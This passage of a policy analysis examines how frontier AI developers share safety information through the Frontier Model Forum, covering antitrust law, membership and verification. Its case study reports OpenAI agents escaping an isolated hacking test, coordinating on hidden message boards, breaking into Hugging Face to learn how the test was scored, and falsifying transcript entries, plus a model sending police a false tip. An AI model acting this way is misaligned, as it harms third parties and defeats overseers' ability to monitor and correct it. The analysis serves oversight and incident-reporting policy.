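Felstead therefore also wants legislation, and supports the Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. The act would generally exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". This would extend the approach of the 2015 cybersecurity act to subjects such as biological weapons. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

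The word "assistance" could allow companies that delayed their releases together to claim that they were helping one another reduce a risk. The agencies could seek an injunction, but customers might be unable to recover what they had already lost. Congress could avoid much of this problem by protecting only information sharing and excluding release plans, prices and agreements to limit output.

For pauses, Felstead proposes a separate, narrow change to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It would let developers agree to pause in response to a defined danger, through a process that was transparent, time-limited and open to review. Congress could adopt the exemption for sharing information without deciding whether to allow pauses. That exemption would leave other legal risks in place, since an injured user could still sue and a company could still violate export rules.

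### The dispute of autumn 2026

The public argument that began in September 2026 was mostly about slowing AI development. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to coordinate a slowdown. As Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Amodei wanted the government to mediate the discussions or at least allow them through "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver might also have covered some information sharing.

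Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

An exemption already had some support in Congress. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. Amodei's essay made the subject much more controversial. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an exemption.

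FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026) noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion. He worried that regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones work together. That is a good reason to reject a broad exemption, but a weaker objection to guidance on sharing jailbreaks. Ferguson himself had voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines.

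AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In October the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competition. Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse but also proposed a way to structure safety talks.

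One senior US official was more open to cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that the official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. That position could apply to information exchange as well as a slowdown, and requesting a business review letter would be a natural response.

### The Buist lawsuit

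On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They seek triple damages and an injunction on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

Their evidence consists of public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance. According to Stan, they also cite his call for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. A section 1 claim requires an agreement, so the companies may answer that executives can support the same idea in public without agreeing to do anything.

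The plaintiffs object to a private agreement on pace. They say they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The case doesn't challenge the Forum's information sharing. The defendants include three of the Forum's six members, but not Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. They also include SpaceXAI, which isn't a member.

The lawsuit could still make members more cautious. If it goes ahead, the plaintiffs might demand records of meetings between the companies, including meetings about jailbreaks, to look for discussion of a slowdown. Company lawyers may also hesitate to ask questions in public after seeing the plaintiffs use Amodei's as evidence. The Forum would be in a stronger position if it could show that its channel carried no discussion of release plans or pace.

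### What antitrust experts prefer

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked experts how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance, including business review letters or FTC advisory opinions. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another said guidance is easier to change than a statute when technology changes.

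The Chamber is a business group that chose its own experts, so their answers are a useful sample of arguments but don't measure opinion across the field. The answers also concerned companies that coordinate releases, which is a harder case than the Forum's exchange. An expert who thinks guidance would be enough for those companies is unlikely to think they need an exemption to warn each other about a jailbreak.

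That is a good reason to try a business review letter or an official statement first. Either would be quicker than legislation and would give company lawyers something definite to rely on. But the experts were asked about antitrust, and even perfect antitrust guidance would not stop a plaintiff from using a safety report against the company that wrote it.

### How aviation protects a report

Airlines and pilots had to worry that the FAA could fine them or suspend their licenses, so Congress and the FAA set written limits on what the agency may do with the information they share.

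| Rule | Protection | Main limits or exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 49 U.S.C. 40123 | The FAA may not disclose safety information that people volunteer if disclosure would discourage them from providing it | The FAA must find that the information helps it do its job and that secrecy is consistent with safety and security |
| 14 CFR Part 193 | The FAA can designate types of volunteered information as protected | Criminal investigations, dangers that remain uncorrected, security threats, and anonymous summaries that explain a change in policy |
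| 14 CFR 13.401 | The FAA may not use data from an approved FOQA program to punish the airline or its employees | Crimes and deliberate acts |
| 14 CFR 91.25 | The FAA may not use a report to NASA in an enforcement action | Accidents and crimes |
| NASA system's penalty waiver | The FAA waives a fine or suspension for a person who reported the event to NASA | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, lack of competence, or another violation in the previous five years |

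The penalty waiver applies even when the FAA learns about a violation from another source. For example, if a controller sees on radar that a pilot has mistakenly entered restricted airspace, the FAA can investigate and record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their license if they sent NASA a report within ten days and meet the other conditions. This gives pilots a personal reason to report promptly.

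The FOQA rule also gives airlines a reason to fix the problems they find. The FAA can withdraw its approval of an airline's program if the airline does not take corrective action that the program's data show is necessary for safety. An AI developer seeking similar protection might have to show that it had fixed a vulnerability, or at least limited the danger, within a reasonable time.

These rules give less protection in civil lawsuits because they mainly restrict the FAA. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal judge gave the airline's ASAP reports a limited privilege, but another federal court refused to recognize such a privilege after a Comair crash in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Airlines have continued to share data despite this uncertainty, so an exchange can work without complete immunity.

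Antitrust has been a smaller problem for ASIAS than it could be for the Forum, because records of descent rates reveal little about fares or future routes.

Congress would find it harder to write equivalent rules for AI. The FAA can promise not to punish an airline because it is the airline's main safety regulator. The FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all take action against AI developers, and none of them can make a promise that binds the others. A federal law could restrict all of them, but it would have to override some state powers.

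Such a law should protect the report but not other evidence of the event. If a model helped someone commit a crime, a victim could still obtain the developer's ordinary logs and test results, but not the frank account the developer wrote for its competitors. The law would also need aviation's exception for deliberate acts. Otherwise, a company could knowingly release a dangerous model and then protect itself by reporting the danger to the Forum.

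### Why drug consortia can rely on contracts

Drug makers have pooled data mostly through contracts, which can set out who may see the data, what they may use it for and who owns the results. eTOX, for example, used secrecy agreements and access classes.

Regulators also advise the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium. Having officials present makes a hidden commercial purpose less likely and gives companies someone to ask when they are unsure, but it does not make an illegal agreement lawful. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly approved.

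Contracts are enough partly because the shared studies give outsiders little reason to sue. A plaintiff learns nothing new about a company's products from a study showing that a well-known poison damages rats' kidneys. When a drug may have seriously harmed someone in a trial, separate rules can require the company to report the suspected harm to the FDA. Under those rules, a safety report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm. AI reporting laws could easily include a similar provision, although it would not keep the report out of court.

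Drug companies also know in advance that some of their work will become public. Since 2016, federal law has required the FDA to publish information about biomarker submissions while continuing to protect trade secrets. A consortium can therefore plan its submission around what outsiders will see.

Like the drug consortia, the Forum relies on a private agreement, but no regulator takes part, and much of what its members share concerns recent weaknesses in products people are using. Its current approach should work well enough for test methods, benchmarks and most jailbreaks. Frank accounts of a company's own mistakes are more like pilots' reports, and companies are unlikely to write many of them without some of the protection pilots have.

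## Deciding who may join

The Forum's exchange reaches six developers, so its admission rules largely determine which companies' users benefit from a safety warning. Legal protection for a safety report does not help a company that never receives the report.

### What the Forum asks of applicants

The four founding companies invited others to join them from the start, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria:

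1. The company must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
2. It must have a safety record. This means publicly acknowledging that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publishing guidelines for dealing with those risks. The company must also show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
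3. It must intend to contribute, by taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and helping to pay for its safety work for at least three years.

The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria don't require a company to share safety information. A member could pay its fees and attend every workshop without ever telling the other members about a jailbreak it had found.

The published criteria do not explain who votes on an application or whether a rejected company can appeal. Each member has one representative on the operating board that oversees the Forum, so an applicant's competitors probably have the final say. No regulator or independent scientist has a seat on the board. Most of the representatives listed in the Forum's annual report work on policy. Anthropic's, for example, is its head of global affairs, and OpenAI's is its head of national security policy.

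Antitrust law gives the members a reason to be careful about refusing applicants. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, whose bylaws let member newspapers block their competitors from joining. A rejected AI developer would probably have to show that exclusion made it harder to compete, and this becomes easier to prove as the exchange becomes more useful.

### The twelve-month test

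The Frontier Model Forum's capability criterion for membership is fairly easy to meet. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A new model can therefore meet this criterion even if it is well behind today's leading models.

Suppose the best score on a scale that combines many benchmarks rises steadily by 10 points a year and now stands at 150. A developer six months behind the leader would score 145, which is above the 140 that the best model scored a year ago, so it would qualify. The rate hardly matters, because any developer less than a year behind can qualify as long as the best models keep improving.

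A developer cannot keep qualifying with the same model. The model that scored 145 would fail the test about six months later, once better models had been in wide use for a year.

Applicants to the Forum are not measured against models with restricted access. At the June 2026 House hearing where Meserole testified, the chairman, Andy Ogles, described a model that was considered too dangerous for public release and went to roughly 50 large companies instead, according to Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. An applicant would not have to outperform that model, however long those companies had been using it.

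The Forum made the definition broad to include more of the companies that could contribute to its work. Yet only Amazon and Meta have joined the founders in more than three years.

### Who is outside

The most obvious company missing from the Forum is SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok models. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the company was about to launch a model developed with Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI cooperated with its rivals outside the Forum in September, when it signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia is not a Forum member either. SpaceXAI may have stayed out by choice, since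 there is no public sign that the Forum has refused it.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not members, nor is Mistral in France. Chinese companies release many of their models with open weights. According to Legis1, Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, acknowledged at the June hearing that open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier. The best of these models would therefore pass the Forum's capability test.

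The Forum does not appear to have gained any members since that hearing. The last membership announcement on its news list dates from May 2024. When the Forum published its method for rating jailbreaks in November 2026, it quoted executives from five companies, all of them existing members.

### The case for a small group

People are more candid with colleagues they know, and staff at six companies can get to know one another well. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. Every member also has specialists who can test a reported jailbreak the day it arrives. A company without a security team might only store the report, which would give attackers another place to steal it from.

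The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a collection of working jailbreaks in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with five recipients and about 64% with fifty.

The risk of leaks is a strong argument for restricting access to working attacks, but most safety lessons are less dangerous. If someone leaked a note advising developers to limit which passwords their agents can reach, attackers would learn very little. eTOX handled a similar problem by sorting data into access classes. The Forum could likewise send an attack to only a few companies and share the defense more widely.

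### What outsiders lose

An attacker who wants help with a weapon can choose whichever model is easiest to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, measured the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. If a warning leads Anthropic to strengthen Claude, the public gains little while attackers can switch to Grok.

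Google's result weakens the argument that members are more competent than outsiders. It is only one test, and Google may have improved its safeguards since July, but membership did not guarantee strong safeguards. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defenses that other developers already use, so the industry already had much of the knowledge that the weaker companies needed.

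The Forum's safety criterion makes the problem worse, because developers with poor safety reviews most need warnings but are unlikely to be admitted. The criterion is reasonable because a careless company could use membership to look responsible. But the Forum could warn such a company about a flaw in its model without making it a member.

Members may gain a commercial advantage too. A ready-made set of tests from a rival saves them research time and lets them sell a safer product. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) made a similar complaint about the White House's unpublished rules for reviewing frontier models, which large companies had seen and open-source developers mostly had not. Closed cooperation also attracts suspicion. When OpenAI revealed in September 2026 that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google, Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI,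 Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the companies' antitrust worries had made many people doubt their motives. The same three companies reportedly plan a standards body without government oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

Chinese developers are a harder case. Members regard some of them as adversaries because of distillation, and export rules may prevent members from sending them technical details. A jailbreak report would not help the developer of an open-weight model much, because users can remove the safeguards. A warning that models at a certain level can help someone make a virus would be more useful, since a developer can withhold a model's weights before release but cannot recall them afterwards. However, a hostile government could learn from the same warning what to look for.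 Governments, rather than six companies, should probably decide whether to share such warnings. Chinese membership of the Forum looks unrealistic for now.

### The planned pilot

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try voluntary information sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It also planned to set up other channels with industry and governments where needed, and to share some tools that were too sensitive to publish. Three months later, the six members were still the only participants.

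The Forum has not named the companies it wants to include or published a start date or terms. Because the sharing agreement is separate from ordinary membership, a new participant might be able to sign it without a board seat or a three-year financial commitment. That would make it much easier for a smaller developer to take part.

The terms of participation will determine how much the pilot achieves. A participant that receives only finished advice will be less able to test its own models than one that receives the jailbreaks themselves. The Forum could require newcomers to contribute before they receive anything, as Kolt and colleagues suggested for developers generally, but a small company may have little to offer at first. It would be better to require good security and a named team that will act on reports, and to expect contributions later. The Forum could also commit to warning any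 developer whose model has a serious flaw, whether or not that developer has signed an agreement.

### Who takes part in aviation and drug safety

The precedents bring in a wider range of people than the Forum's exchange does.

| | Forum's exchange | US aviation (ASIAS and CAST) | Drug consortia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Six AI developers | 45 airlines among more than 250 ASIAS participants in 2024, plus aircraft and engine makers | More than a dozen drug makers in the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium; 13 in eTOX by 2014 |
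| Workers | No representatives | Pilots' and controllers' unions | No separate representatives |
| Regulators | None | The FAA, which helps lead both programs | US, European and Japanese regulators as advisers to the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium |
| Outside researchers | None | MITRE and NASA | Universities and research institutes |
| What a company brings | Fees, participation, and evidence of capability and safety | Its own safety data | Studies, compounds or expertise |

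An airline gets access to the industry's combined results in ASIAS by signing an agreement and contributing its own data. This discourages free riders and improves the results, because each new airline adds flights to the pool. The same rule would be harder to apply to AI developers. Every airline produces flight data every day, but a developer might go months without finding a jailbreak that is new to the others. A strict quota would encourage it to send trivial ones.

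An exchange that includes nearly every airline can still leave out an operator that creates much of the danger, and its members may not see all the data they need. Before the Washington collision, the Army did not belong to ASIAS, and PSA Airlines belonged but could not see the radar data on helicopters.

Drug consortia can be more selective about members because outsiders can also use a biomarker once the FDA has qualified it. Outsiders similarly benefit when the Forum publishes an issue brief or its jailbreak ratings. The Forum has no comparable way to share the vulnerabilities themselves with outsiders, although it could publish an account of each one after developers had fixed it.

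The Forum differs most from aviation in the kind of company that takes part. ASIAS centers on airlines, which mostly operate aircraft that other companies build, whereas the Forum's members are mainly companies that develop AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run other developers' models for their cloud customers, but those customers are not represented in the exchange.

### What the missing groups would add

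Staff often see a failure before senior managers do, and they may disagree with managers about how serious it is. Controllers in Washington proposed moving the helicopter route more than a decade before the collision. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be an engineer who notices an agent bypassing its restrictions, or an analyst who reads suspicious conversations. Under the Forum's arrangement, the company decides whether the other members hear about it. Most AI workers have no union that could fill a seat, as the pilots' union does, but the Forum could let them report directly to a neutral person, who would remove identifying details before passing anything on. The Forum would need strict rules on what staff could send, since a report might reveal trade secrets.

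A regulator could pass a warning to companies outside the Forum and notice when several developers report the same problem. It could also discourage members from sharing their progress, but only if they do not fear punishment for what they admit. The drug consortia suggest a compromise in which officials advise on methods and definitions without receiving every raw report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US agency that tests models, would be a natural choice because developers already have voluntary channels to it and it lacks the FAA's power to punish.

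Outside researchers could check whether a reported flaw is real, and they can find flaws that a company's own staff have missed. The Forum already works with them outside the exchange. Biosafety experts attend its working groups every two months, and the AI Safety Fund, which it now manages, has awarded more than $9 million to 23 recipients in two rounds. The fund supported a project by the research group SecureBio that produced the Virology Capabilities Test. Giving a few researchers access to the jailbreak collection would modestly extend this work, and they could sign the same confidentiality terms as company staff. They would need permission to warn any developer whose model was affected, or their findings would reach only the six members.

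Businesses that use AI models see how the models perform with real customers, old software and badly written instructions. A bank might find that an assistant approves payments it should have questioned, even though the model passed all the developer's tests. If the bank keeps its own records, the developer may never learn of the problem. Businesses can also act on a warning without waiting for a new model, for instance by requiring a person to approve each payment. Meserole told Congress that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government were especially exposed to AI-assisted attacks. Most of them could do little with a jailbreak report, but they could use a short warning with instructions.

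Many organizations that use AI are willing to join an industry body. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open standards for AI agents, reported 305 members in October, including the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation. It grew that fast partly because members have no reason to hide open standards from one another. A safety exchange with that many members could circulate advice and collect accounts of failures, while a much smaller group handled working attacks.

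## Checking that members share what they should

Because the Forum's exchange is voluntary, a member can receive its rivals' warnings without sending any worth having. Anyone deciding how far to rely on the exchange would want to check three things:

- whether each report is true;
- whether the sender left out anything important;
- whether recipients used the report only as the agreement allows.

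A developer that passes one check may still fail another. For example, it could send three accurate reports of minor jailbreaks and say nothing about a model that had broken into another company's computers.

### What the Forum is known to check

The Frontier Model Forum is not publicly known to perform any of the three checks. The legal and technical arrangements it describes protect a report as it passes between companies, but they don't show whether the report is accurate or complete. The unpublished agreement may give someone a right to audit members.

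Recipients can do part of the first check themselves. A company that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own model, and if the jailbreak works, the report is worth acting on. If it fails, the recipient learns less, because the jailbreak may work only on the sender's model and the list of permitted uses covers tests of the recipient's own systems. Reports about capabilities are harder to check. If a developer warns that its unreleased model is unusually good at virology, no other member can run the model to confirm this.

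Misuse by a recipient is also hard to detect. Makers of AI benchmarks sometimes plant a unique string of characters in their test files so they can later tell whether a model has trained on them. A sender could mark a collection of jailbreaks the same way. But the agreement allows members to train their models to refuse shared jailbreaks, so the sender could learn that a rival had trained on the collection but not whether it did so for a permitted purpose.

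### How the older consortia check

| | US aviation | Drug consortia | Forum's exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the report true? | Analysts compare flight recorders with radar and with written accounts | Several laboratories run the tests, and a regulator reviews the evidence | Recipients can try a jailbreak on their own models |
| Is anything missing? | Recorders capture events automatically, and the FAA has its own radar data and mandatory reports | Regulators can ask for more data on a proposed biomarker, but companies choose what to put in a shared archive | No public check |
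| Did recipients use it properly? | MITRE holds the data and mostly gives participants combined results | Access classes and secrecy agreements limit who sees what | A list of permitted uses, with no public means of enforcing it |

Aviation is the best of the three at catching omissions. A pilot can choose not to report a steep descent, but the flight recorder captures it anyway. Airlines choose whether to join ASIAS, but one that sends in its flight data every month would have to deliberately remove a record to hide an embarrassing flight, while a Forum member can hide an event just by not reporting it.

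Recorders miss whatever nobody set them to measure, which is why the FAA's independent radar data mattered so much after the Washington collision.

Drug makers are better at checking whether a result is true, as the outside regrading of the kidney slides showed. But this check covered only the studies that companies submitted, so it could not reveal what was still in their archives.

The drug and aviation industries prevent misuse mainly by limiting what competitors receive. For example, an airline can't exploit a rival's flight records because it never sees them. The Forum's members need the actual jailbreak to test their models, so they have to trust one another more.

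### Why reports cannot reveal what is missing

Two hypothetical industries, each with six AI developers, both produce 18 incident reports a year. In the candid industry, each developer has three incidents a year and reports all of them. In the secretive industry, each has ten and reports 30%.

| | Candid industry | Secretive industry |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at each developer | 3 | 10 |
| Reports from each developer | 3 | 3 |
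| Reports each developer receives from the other five | 15 | 15 |
| Incidents in the whole industry | 18 | 60 |
| Incidents that stay hidden | 0 | 42 |

A developer receives 15 reports in either industry, so it cannot tell from the count which industry it is in. Kolt and colleagues' proposal to share only with developers that contribute would not help, because every developer here contributes the same number of reports. The secretive industry is also likely to hide its worst incidents, so the 15 reports a developer receives there may be mostly trivial.

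Changes in the number of reports over time can mislead too. If the secretive developers started reporting 60% of their incidents, their reports would double and AI would seem to be getting more dangerous, even though the companies had only become more honest. If they also halved their incidents to five each, each would still file three reports, and the count would show neither improvement.

Telling the two industries apart requires a second source that doesn't depend on the developers' willingness to report. Suppose customers, victims and outside researchers discover ten incidents in the secretive industry, and developers had already reported three of them through the exchange. That suggests developers report about 30% of incidents, so the 18 reports imply a total of about 18 × 10 / 3 = 60. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and counting how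 many turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is reliable only if outsiders find reported and unreported incidents equally often. A company will probably report an incident more readily if it expects the news to come out anyway. If, for that reason, companies had already reported eight of the ten incidents that outsiders found to the exchange, the estimate would be 18 × 10 / 8, or about 23, and would miss most of the unreported incidents.

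An inspector with access to a developer's internal list of incidents could do much better. If the developer has shared three of its ten incidents and the inspector picks two of the ten at random, the inspector has about a 93% chance (1 − 3/10 × 2/9) of finding at least one that the developer withheld. This only works if the internal list is complete, and a company can overlook its most serious incident for weeks.

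### Who learned of the Hugging Face break-in, and when

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test of hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face published its account first, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI then described the events in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report.

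| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an unauthorized message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders handling it did not know about the message board, and testing later resumed |
| July 8 to 13 | Agents set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, announced it publicly |
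| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies compared evidence |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it publicly disclosed the attack, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It discovered the attack through its own monitoring and later learned the source through its contact with OpenAI. The public learned of OpenAI's part five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

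OpenAI could have shared what its staff saw in late May, even though it could not have warned anyone about the break-in before learning of it. With hindsight, the company concluded that some early signs should have led to a faster response. The tests ran without monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI found that its current system for such monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

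### What the outside inquiry could see

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report. They reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

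They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the behavior.

The inquiry was a useful check on OpenAI's first account. In July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. This matters to other developers because protecting the solutions would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

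Wijk and colleagues also checked whether their evidence was complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI had given them for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They could check this because they had two records of the same events, the board and the transcripts. The Forum's members generally don't have two records of one another's incidents.

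Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, a weakness that flight recorders do not have. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI seems more confident, stating in its technical report that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope.

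They also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze it. They warned that the model had made errors and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

The more serious limits came from the terms of the inquiry. It covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the May warning signs and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators reported that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they had noted.

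So the inquiry explained the agents' behavior well, but it could not establish when OpenAI knew enough to warn other companies. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI praised the report to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, but said it barely discussed OpenAI's organizational failures. METR itself has described a much fuller kind of investigation that would trace misbehavior to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes would work. It could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

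### What California and the EU were told

On August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, most of the law's categories require serious harm, such as injury or major property damage after a loss of control.

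The exception is the category for deceptive models, which excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A lawyer could argue that this exclusion shouldn't apply, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their willingness to deceive the company. Another could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that Wijk and colleagues saw no sign in the agents' reasoning that they meant to fool people. The incident would also have had to materially increase catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgment.

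California also has a problem with missing reports. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the incident, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026). The European Commission's AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their agents' break-ins to be insufficient and sent both companies formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing the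 replies and could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

Whether the EU's reporting duty applied is disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

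Even a full report to the EU might not have reached OpenAI's competitors. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require developers to share lessons across the industry or require outsiders to investigate an incident.

### Where the incident fits in the Forum's agreement

The break-in fits best under capabilities of concern, which include offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. It fits the threats category poorly because the models were the attackers. The flaws the agents exploited in OpenAI's package software count as vulnerabilities, but the software is an ordinary commercial product, and OpenAI reported the flaws to its maker, JFrog.

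It is unknown whether the Forum circulated any notice of the incident. In its accounts, OpenAI mentions working with Hugging Face, JFrog, the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, but doesn't mention the Forum. The omission proves little because the Forum's exchange is confidential.

The observations from late May are harder to classify, but OpenAI could have shared them under "model autonomy". It could have sent a short message saying that agents in isolated tests were finding ways to reach the internet and one another, and suggesting that other members check their own. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. An early warning might have led them to look sooner, though nobody can say whether it would have prevented anything. Hugging Face is not a Forum member, so it would not have received the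 warning.

### What a recorder or a regulator would have added

A recorder-based system would have relied less on OpenAI's staff recognizing the importance of what they saw. The company could have set a limit in advance, as airlines do for descent rates, so that any agent reaching the internet from an offline test automatically counted as an event. According to OpenAI's timeline, the first such event happened on May 26. If several developers had sent such events to a neutral analyst, the analyst could have noticed the pattern more than a month before the attack.

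In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what agents did and look for root causes. They count an event as a "control incident" even if it affects nobody outside the company, and they provide channels for reporting near misses to them. The logs would be the closest thing AI has to a flight recorder, but developers would still hold them and decide whether to take part.

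Someone also has to read the logs, because a company can honestly report every incident it knows about and still leave out the most important one. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Hoefer reports that the company did not detect it until late September. In another case, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had used a dormant German wiki as a message board for two months, posting about 18,000 times.

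A regulator's review would have helped more with the questions that OpenAI kept out of the METR inquiry. Reviewers who worked the way the FDA does would have asked for the May and June records, requested an analysis that did not depend on OpenAI's own model, and tested the proposed fixes. They would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, because the attack took less than a week, but their findings could still have helped other developers if the regulator was allowed to share them.

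A regulator can also learn about incidents without a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had not filed a report on a further incident, known as "RubyGems", but that the Commission said it knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. However, a regulator that hears about incidents informally cannot tell how many it has missed, and neither can a Forum member.

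### Outside checks now under way

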